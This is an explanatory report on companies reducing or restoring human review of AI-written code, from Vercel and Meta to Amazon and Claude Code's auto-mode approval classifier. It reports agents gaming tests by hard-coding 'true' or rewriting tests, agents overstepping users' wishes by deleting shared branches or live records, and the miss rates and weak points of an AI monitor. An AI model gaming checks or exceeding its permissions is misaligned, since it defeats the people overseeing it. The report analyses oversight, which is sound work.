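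Vercel distinguishes between agreeing on what to build and checking that it works, and argues that most changes to a mature codebase need only the check, which AI can do well. It uses a language model to label each pull request as high or low risk. High-risk changes affect areas such as logins, payments, security or data integrity. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off. Vercel therefore treats changes to tests as safe to automate, while Meta blocks runbooks that appear to work on tests.

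The model must quote lines from the change before it assigns a label. Vercel tuned it to err toward false alarms, because a wrong "high" adds one unnecessary review, while a wrong "low" can release dangerous code. Even so, it labels 7 percent of changes affecting data integrity and 8 percent of security changes as low risk. Vercel limits the danger with two fixed rules. A pull request that alters at least 100 files always counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the codebase always need a human reviewer.

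### Three phases and a way to stop

In the first phase, the model labeled pull requests but nothing else changed. Vercel compared the labels with its own judgments and spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions. In the second phase, the model posted its label and reasons on each pull request, and engineers could mark them as wrong. Low-risk changes received automatic approval only in the third phase.

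Vercel decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate tripled from 1.7 to 5.1 percent, if withdrawals of released versions rose above 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. These were reinstatement triggers, like those in GSA's plan for utility bills, but the limit on reverts was loose. Engineers reverted only about 0.4 percent of low-risk changes that had a reviewer. That rate would have had to rise thirteenfold to reach the limit if it applied only to low-risk changes, and even more if it applied to all changes. Vercel also refers to a safety threshold of 1 percent for unreviewed changes, which is much more useful.

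Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 that had a reviewer. By the rule of three, the true revert rate for unreviewed changes was probably below about 0.45 percent, well under Vercel's threshold.

It is much weaker evidence that review made no difference. If review had no effect, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time by chance. The data also fit a modest increase in reverts when nobody reviews a change. A trial would need roughly 5,800 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. At 400 pull requests a week, that would take more than six months even if every one were low risk.

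Vercel calls the reviewed changes a control group, but engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. They may have asked for help with the ones they felt least sure about, which would have made the reviewed group riskier from the start. Reverts also count only problems that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. A small bug that an engineer corrected with another change would not be counted, nor would a security weakness that no one had found.

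Only one withdrawal during the experiment involved an incident. The model had labeled the change that caused it as high risk, and a human reviewer had approved the change. Vercel emphasizes that the model flagged the danger and the reviewer missed it. One case is little evidence of how often that happens, but it shows that human reviewers don't always catch dangerous changes.

Reviewers went from handling 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and they reached large, high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of almost 25. They raised security concerns on 27.2 percent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 percent. The lighter workload may have contributed to this increase, but so may the warnings that the model now posted on each of these changes. By Vercel's measure, the share of high-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4 to 11.9 percent.

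Vercel's engineers still review code every week, so the company could restore mandatory review more easily than one that had dismissed its reviewers. But each author now submits 46 percent more pull requests, so if the numbers of authors and reviewers stayed the same, each reviewer would have about 19 to review a week instead of 13.

### A team that forbids human review

In July 2025, three people at StrongDM, whose software manages who can use a company's systems, started a team to find out how much they could build without writing code by hand. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, says the team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer and one of the three, calls the original idea a hunch. The team had seen AI agents get better at long programming tasks, but it had no record of low error rates in its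 own code, the kind of record a RACER runbook needs.

People on the team decide what the software should do and how to test it. Ordinary tests were not enough because agents could cheat. An agent could pass a narrow test by making a function always return "true", or it could rewrite the test to match its code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a programmer who had visited the team, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. Willison was surprised to see security software built this way.

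Another AI model judges the results by estimating what share of attempts, across all the scenarios, would satisfy a user. The team calls this share "satisfaction". To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the agents built working copies of services that the product connects to, such as Slack and Google Docs. They checked these copies against widely used public software written for the real services, which gave them a standard from outside the team.

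Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a model judging code may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. Hidden scenarios make cheating harder but do not solve this problem. A high satisfaction score could also conceal a rare failure that gives an outsider access to a customer's files. McCarthy reports no defect or incident rates, so readers cannot tell how well the method works in practice.

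Cost may limit how many companies copy this approach. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room to improve. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer and considers the approach much less interesting at that price.

Meta and Vercel keep people reviewing their riskier changes, so some engineers stay in practice and know the code. If StrongDM's team wanted human review back, its engineers would be out of practice and would have to start with a product whose code none of them had read. The Stanford article warns that the skills needed to investigate a serious failure may disappear in the same way.

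### Meta's reviews of product risks

Meta has also automated decisions that no test suite checks. Before it releases a new feature, the company assesses whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information. Until 2025, people did almost all these assessments, and a feature could not reach users until they approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the assessments.

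Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally decides whether to ask for a human review.

Meta said it was simplifying decisions, automating only low-risk ones, and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, later gave further reasons in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (2026): Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, experts used to spend hours filling in standard forms, and AI can find problems while engineers are still writing the code.

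Critics doubted that the automated decisions would all be low-risk. Internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating decisions on sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they release products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought Meta needed AI in order to work quickly and well, but that people still had to check the AI's work.

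Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that AI can only repeat patterns from past assessments and so cannot identify new risks. This overstates the limits of current AI. They argue more convincingly that a system that learns from Meta's past approvals may reproduce the company's past standards, including its mistakes. They want regulators to require assessments that outsiders can examine.

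Software engineers usually find out quickly if a change breaks a page and can often undo it, but harm to a teenager's mental health may take years to recognize and cannot be undone. Incident rates are therefore a poor guide to whether these reviews work, and Meta needs another way to learn about errors. It told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. These audits could reveal errors if Meta chooses the projects at random and the auditors investigate them properly instead of relying on the product team's answers.

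### After the risk reviewers left

In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 employees from its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*. Most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and other risks. Protti said that a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. People would still review new or high-risk projects and audit the low-risk ones afterward.

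The employees Meta cut may have been enough to do by hand all the reviews it automated. If the company conducts 30,000 reviews a year, automates 90 percent of them, and would otherwise need four hours for each, the automated reviews would take 108,000 hours, or about 60 full-time jobs. At eight hours each, they would take about 120 jobs. Meta could fill those jobs with other employees, since its *Privacy Progress Update* reports more than 3,000 who work mainly on privacy. But some of them build privacy tools or do other work, and they would need time to learn how to question a product team's plans.

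Meta also has legal reasons to keep some ability to review. The Federal Trade Commission has supervised its handling of personal data since 2012, and current and former employees told NPR that this oversight made privacy reviews of products mandatory. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. If people still do those reviews, experienced staff in Ireland could help train others.

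Later cuts probably made it harder to return to human review. In May 2026, Meta dismissed about 8,000 people and moved 7,000 others into AI work, as Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. The company had considered shrinking many teams by up to 60 percent. It called off a second round of cuts planned for November, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). That preserved some jobs, but Klaric describes teams that had already lost key engineers to data-labeling work, and with them knowledge of the systems those engineers had maintained.

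Meta's content moderators, who decide which posts to remove, have had similar losses. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, cites employees who told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk by a third or a half. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Meta denies that moderation is failing and says its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts that break its rules. Even if that is correct, an employee who spots a remaining mistake still needs to find someone with the knowledge and authority to correct it.

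## Bringing back human review of AI-written code

While Meta, Vercel and StrongDM were cutting back human review of code, other organizations seemed to be returning to it. Projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, began reviewing most of the agent-written changes they merged. Amazon tightened its rules after a series of outages in March 2026. A survey in August 2026 found that companies were less willing than in July to let AI agents change live systems without human approval.

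### More reviews on GitHub

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced the history of pull requests in a sample of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human-written changes. The researchers think projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, but later came to review it much as they review anyone else's.

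Written rules can explain only part of this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 very popular GitHub projects. About 87 of those policies (74 percent) required human involvement.

It is also possible that few projects changed their habits, and that agents spread to projects that already reviewed most changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found no recorded review, by a person or by software, for 61 percent of them. The share was only 29 percent in projects where the data also included human-written pull requests, which implies 74 percent in the remaining projects. With a gap that large, a change in which projects use agents could greatly reduce the overall share without review.

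By contrast, Yu and colleagues, whose study Agarwal and colleagues discuss, followed individual reviewers and found that over time they approved more agent-written changes and commented less.

Both findings can be true, because one concerns how many changes get reviewed and the other how each reviewer behaves. Suppose reviewers once looked at half of all agent-written changes and caught 60 percent of the errors in them, or 30 percent of all errors. If they now look at 86 percent of changes, they must catch more than about 35 percent of the errors in those changes to stop more errors than before.

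Yu's result does not prove that reviewers became careless, however, because the agents' code may have improved over the same period.

### Whether the person who ran the agent is a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who ran the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests. The author was the only person to examine 21.5 percent of human-written ones. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

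A developer who reviews code written by her AI agent may notice slips that she would overlook in her own work. But she wrote the instructions, and if she misunderstood the task, the code will probably reflect her misunderstanding. She also wants the job finished. If she is the only reviewer, no colleague becomes familiar with the code, and spreading that familiarity was one purpose of review at Meta. An organization that wants a second opinion, or someone else who could take over the work, should therefore treat her as the author and have another person review the code.

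AI agents also do much of the reviewing. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that agents were the only reviewers of 58 percent of the reviewed agent-written changes and 53 percent of the reviewed human-written ones. Counting changes that had no review, at least one person reviewed about 30 percent of the agent-written changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones.

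On agent-written changes, 26 percent of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with 2 percent on human-written changes. A developer could give such an instruction after studying the code closely or after seeing only an error message. The remaining comments include brief ones such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), which are no better evidence that anyone read the code.

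A missing review record is also ambiguous. GitHub does not record whether a developer read every line in her own editor before submitting it, or went through it with a colleague in person. Some of these developers may therefore have read the code, unlike the Navy's approving officials, who signed without reading. The count also includes pull requests that were never merged, and a project has little reason to review a change it has abandoned.

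### Amazon's outages and a disputed rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week, including one that lasted about six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about them. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the note described incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread effects, and connected them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". It listed the use of generative AI tools without fully established safeguards as one contributing factor. Fortune (2026) reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

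The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, a new rule described in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from the tool, based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also specifically denied having a senior sign-off rule, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, still presents the extra senior reviews as fact.

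The two accounts of the outages conflict less than they seem to. Amazon was counting incidents from a single week, while the deleted passage referred to a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is also AI-assisted, even if she wrote all the code herself. These explanations do not reconcile the accounts of the sign-off rule, and Amazon's denial is explicit.

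### What Amazon did require

Amazon had confirmed a different rule a few weeks earlier. In December 2025, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a disruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access controls, GeekWire reported. But the company also introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

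Internal documents described a 90-day "code safety reset" in Amazon's retail business, covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it, according to NDTV. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the company wanted "controlled friction" while it strengthened longer-term safeguards.

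According to these reports, the rule depended on which system an engineer was changing, regardless of her seniority or whether she had used AI. Amazon could therefore deny that it had imposed new approval requirements on users of AI tools, while still requiring more review of some AI-assisted code.

If the reset began in March, the 90 days ended in June. It is unclear what replaced the second review. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident. The update directly addresses the bad advice but does not require anyone to review code.

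A fixed end date is simple to administer and reassures engineers that the delay is temporary, but the extra review can end before the problem is fixed. The factory rules instead keep a supplier on tightened inspection until its results improve.

In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders told engineers in a memo that long-term outcomes are the best measure of their work, and warned that counts such as code changes and reviews could do harm if managers turned them into targets (published in Terkowitz 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The warning is sensible, because an engineer can meet a review target by approving changes without reading them. But the leaders also acknowledged that outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to measure. A team might therefore not learn for months that its reviews had become perfunctory.

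### Finding time for a second reviewer

Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, according to Fortune. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company's cloud business, objected that mandatory peer review needs the people Amazon had been laying off. The total does not show how many senior engineers were cut, so the effect on review capacity is unknown.

If a senior engineer had to approve five changes a week from each of six colleagues and spent 20 minutes on each change, she would need ten hours a week. If she could spare only an hour and a half, she would have three minutes per change, about as long as the busiest Navy official had for each cardholder's statement.

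Experience may matter as much as time. To prevent the outage that Amazon attributed to bad advice, a reviewer would probably have had to know that the wiki was out of date. Someone who had worked on the system for years would be more likely to know this than a recent hire.

### Companies that changed their plans

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys businesses about whether they let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among companies with autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August. The June figure from an earlier survey, described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, appears to be a share of all respondents, including some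 without such agents, which makes it lower than a share of only the companies that have them. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the sample size for July.

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or are preparing for unreviewed changes, all respondents | 66% | Not reported | 47% |
| Allow or are preparing for unreviewed changes, companies with agents | Not reported | 75% | 56% |
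| Expect to keep human approval, companies with agents | Not reported | 20% | 42% |

The 19-point fall from July to August is probably too large to be due to chance. If the same proportion of respondents had agents in both months, the percentages are based on about 91 companies in July and 118 in August. For random samples of those sizes, the margin of error on the fall would be about 13 points.

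But the samples were not random. For each survey, VentureBeat recruited a separate group of readers and panel members who chose to take part. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53 percent of August's group, compared with 44 percent of the earlier one. This does not explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among those decision-makers, from 88 to 61 percent. The groups may still have differed in other ways, so the surveys do not show that any particular company changed its mind.

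Much of the change was in companies' plans. Between June and August, the share of all respondents preparing to allow unreviewed changes fell from 33 to 20 percent. The share that already allowed them fell from 34 to 27 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that drops a plan to end review only has to keep its reviewers, which is much easier than bringing them back.

Plumb does not identify a cause. Failures after release may have contributed. Of the August respondents who test their AI systems before release, 61 percent said that at least one system had passed the tests and then failed a customer in the past year.

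Although the share of companies with agents that expected to keep human approval had doubled, spending plans did not change to match. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 31 percent of respondents chose human review in July and 30 percent in August. Some companies may already have had enough reviewers, and others may keep the approval step while their agents produce more changes than the reviewers can read.

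### Getting reviewers to read

Amazon apparently needed only days to announce a second review for its most important retail systems, while Boeing took years to restore its inspections. A software company can change its approval settings almost at once. The reports on the reset give no figures for errors caught, so it is harder to tell whether the second reviewer finds anything. Adding a second reviewer can even make the first less careful if each assumes, as the mortgage signers did, that someone else has checked.

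Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed 3,100 articles and online discussions by programmers about code review. They concluded that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organizes their work. This theory is based on programmers' opinions, and the researchers offer it for others to test.

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 programmers in 31 countries what would make them willing to review an AI-written change. Respondents wanted the change to be limited in scope and to come with a reason and evidence of testing beyond the automated checks. They also wanted someone to answer their questions and take responsibility for the code after it merged. Otherwise, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change. These are stated intentions, and a reviewer under pressure from a manager might approve the change anyway.

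A company could add these conditions to its rule, requiring whoever runs the agent to explain and test a change before asking a colleague to read it. Reviewers would then spend less time working out what each change was for, and authors would submit fewer changes because each would take longer to prepare.

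## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

An AI coding agent runs commands and opens files as it works, so it can delete data or expose a password before anyone reviews the code it writes. The finished code may not show that this happened. Many coding agents therefore show permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before it runs.

Developers often give approval prompts less attention than they give code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none, perhaps because heavy users of agents hear about more incidents.

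At the start of 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required the user's approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. By November, a second AI model was making most of these approval decisions by default.

### How the prompts disappeared

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) showed that many users had already turned the prompts off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

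That may be right, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Experienced users may also have given Claude harder tasks, which need more guidance.

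In March, Anthropic added an optional auto mode to Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93 percent of approval prompts and describes "approval fatigue", the same decline in attention that hospitals see with medication alerts. In auto mode, harmless actions such as reading files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. A separate AI model, called a classifier, judges most other actions. It makes a quick first decision and reasons more carefully only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to argue for approval.

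In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action.

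By August, the approval rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or employer had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), except in organizations using a special configuration for US health-privacy rules, where sessions still started with manual approval.

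Between the March and August reports, the share of prompts that users rejected fell from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have become less attentive, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of users had probably changed too, since people who switched to auto mode no longer saw most prompts. Anthropic took the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people were approving by reflex. Since the rate alone doesn't prove this, the company also tested whether people noticed a dangerous request.

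### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they approved Claude's actions while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

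| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers stopped only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 percent of those it stopped.

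Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Repetition probably made the testers less attentive, but people who approved everything quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often. Placing the dangerous command at random would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not report whether the vendor did so.

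Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were working on code that was not theirs and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting her own company's database. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. A modest difference in care would not close the gap, because even people who stopped four times as many commands as the testers did would have stopped only 54 percent of them.

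The experiment gives no false alarm rate, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent figure from March suggests that auto mode was far from blocking everything, though it comes from an earlier version. Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constantly asking people to approve actions does not work, but noted that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

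Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

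These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred across all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged, for example, 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. For *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each action when Claude is working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, the comparison makes manual approval look worse than it is.

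### Looking less closely, with and without noticing

People sometimes decide to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of AI described accepting its work without examining it. Some did so deliberately because the task mattered little, they were short of time, or the AI had done well before. One said the problem was discipline, not awareness.

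Others noticed only afterward that they had been skipping checks. One participant realized how little she had been checking when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another said that when he was very busy, he might not realize he was working mindlessly. Users can decide to resume checking when the stakes rise only if they know they have stopped.

The researchers then watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

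In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did at least one check beyond the required tests, but often they only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, their checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they did not recognize what it meant. A company that counted clicks, questions or test runs would have recorded many of these failed reviews as careful.

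A visible failure seemed to restore attention, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task where the agent's code had failed its tests, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one successful task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence about how long renewed attention lasts.

Participants also fixed 51 percent of hidden defects in the second half, compared with 28 percent in the first. By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks, which may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain the improvement. Skill in Python, the language used, made a measurable difference, but experience with AI agents did not. Participants reviewed finished code rather than permission prompts, but a prompt usually gives the user even less evidence to examine.

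### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests to approve a single action.

Users can compare an agent's plan with what they wanted, but a single command is harder to judge. If Claude asks to run a script, the prompt may show the script's name but not what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. Users had set the agent to run without asking in 80 of these, and the prompt had contained too little information for an informed choice in 31, with some reports involving both problems.

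The 39 percent does not measure how well people detect danger. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's guide to these settings, a user who rejects a plan can tell Claude what to change and keep planning. Many rejections are therefore probably ordinary revisions, such as asking for a simpler design. Nobody has reported a test that hid dangerous steps in plans, so it is unclear whether people would catch more of them when reviewing plans.

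A sound plan can also lead to a harmful action. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own records, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a codebase). Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to "clean up old branches" might have looked fine to a reviewer. Reviewing plans helps people decide what an agent should do, but something still has to check its actions.

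Per-action prompts also make it hard to object to a whole approach. A user who refuses one command may soon face another aimed at the same result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out the approach behind it. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button treats a tired user's click as a lasting preference. By August, 62 percent of Claude Code users had clicked it for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

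Asking people to write their own rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with people who were not software professionals. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules participants wrote blocked fewer unauthorized actions than approving each action or letting an AI model decide. Participants had explicitly approved most of the unauthorized actions that an agent took.

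### When asking about everything catches less

If attention declines with each request, a system that asks more questions can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a capacity C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20 percent. For the nth request, the chance is

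r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer can check 25. The table compares asking the reviewer about every action with using software to select the riskiest ones. It assumes that the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the requests.

| Actions the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions caught |
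|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Asking the reviewer to check 40 actions works best here. If she checks only 20, she stays alert but never sees three of the dangerous actions. She sees all the dangerous actions if she checks 100, but approves almost half of them.

The advantage depends on how well the software selects actions for review. Forty actions chosen at random would include about four dangerous ones, and the reviewer would catch 3.8 of them, fewer than if she saw everything. Reducing the number of prompts without knowing which ones matter would therefore let more dangerous actions through.

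Turan ran the model in a simulation on 125 deliberately difficult actions. With a capacity of 25, the best policy asked for approval of about 64 percent of the actions and let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 percent when the system asked about everything. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue. No one has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers, and the model does not let its simulated reviewers recover after a break.

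It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. If reviewers stopped 17 percent during the first 50 requests and 5 percent afterward, they would catch about 1.1 of the 10 dangerous actions when asked about all 100, and about 1.5 when asked about only the selected 40. Fewer prompts would help a little, but most of the dangerous actions would still go ahead.

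One way to shorten the list is to ask only about actions that the user cannot undo. Anthropic estimated in its February study that eight in every 1,000 actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. A person could review eight requests carefully. But an AI model made that estimate from limited information. Some technically reversible actions, such as changing a live database, can also do a lot of harm before anyone reverses them.

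### Who chooses the default

Users can change Claude Code's mode at any time with a keyboard shortcut, and those who had already set their own default keep it. Employers can set a default for everyone or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic. Some employers may have legal duties to keep people involved in an agent's decisions.

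Anthropic sets the default for users who have not chosen a setting themselves. The company noted in February that its earlier default had pushed new users toward approving each action, and the new default pushes them away from it. The change formally removed review, with a date and published evidence. But unlike the organizations in the cases from GSA to Vercel, which dropped their own checks, Anthropic is a supplier that changed how its customers check Anthropic's own product.

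Anthropic benefits if customers find Claude faster to use, so it has the same conflict of interest as a factory supplier that approves lighter inspection of its own goods. It reports that business users of auto mode submitted about 25 percent more pull requests, but the teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic's argument for the change can still be correct, but customers have reason to want independent evidence.

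A single default also cannot suit everyone's tolerance for risk. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 actions from three points of view. It rated 45 of them safe from the cautious point of view and 87 from the pragmatic one. Real people may differ less or more than the simulated reviewers, but a company handling medical records will probably want more approval prompts than a student writing a game.

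Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That leaves the user to recognize when the stakes are high and remember to switch modes. An employer can make review more reliable by writing rules that require the user's approval before particular commands run, even in auto mode.

### Returning control to someone who has stopped watching

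When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user to approve actions again. Users cannot change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asks about.

If false alarms were independent and occurred at the March rate of 0.4 percent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions, and it would take about 5,000 actions to accumulate 20. Three consecutive blocks therefore usually have a common cause. Anthropic says the classifier typically lacks information about the user's systems, but an agent that repeatedly attempts something harmful would produce the same pattern, so the user has to work out which happened.

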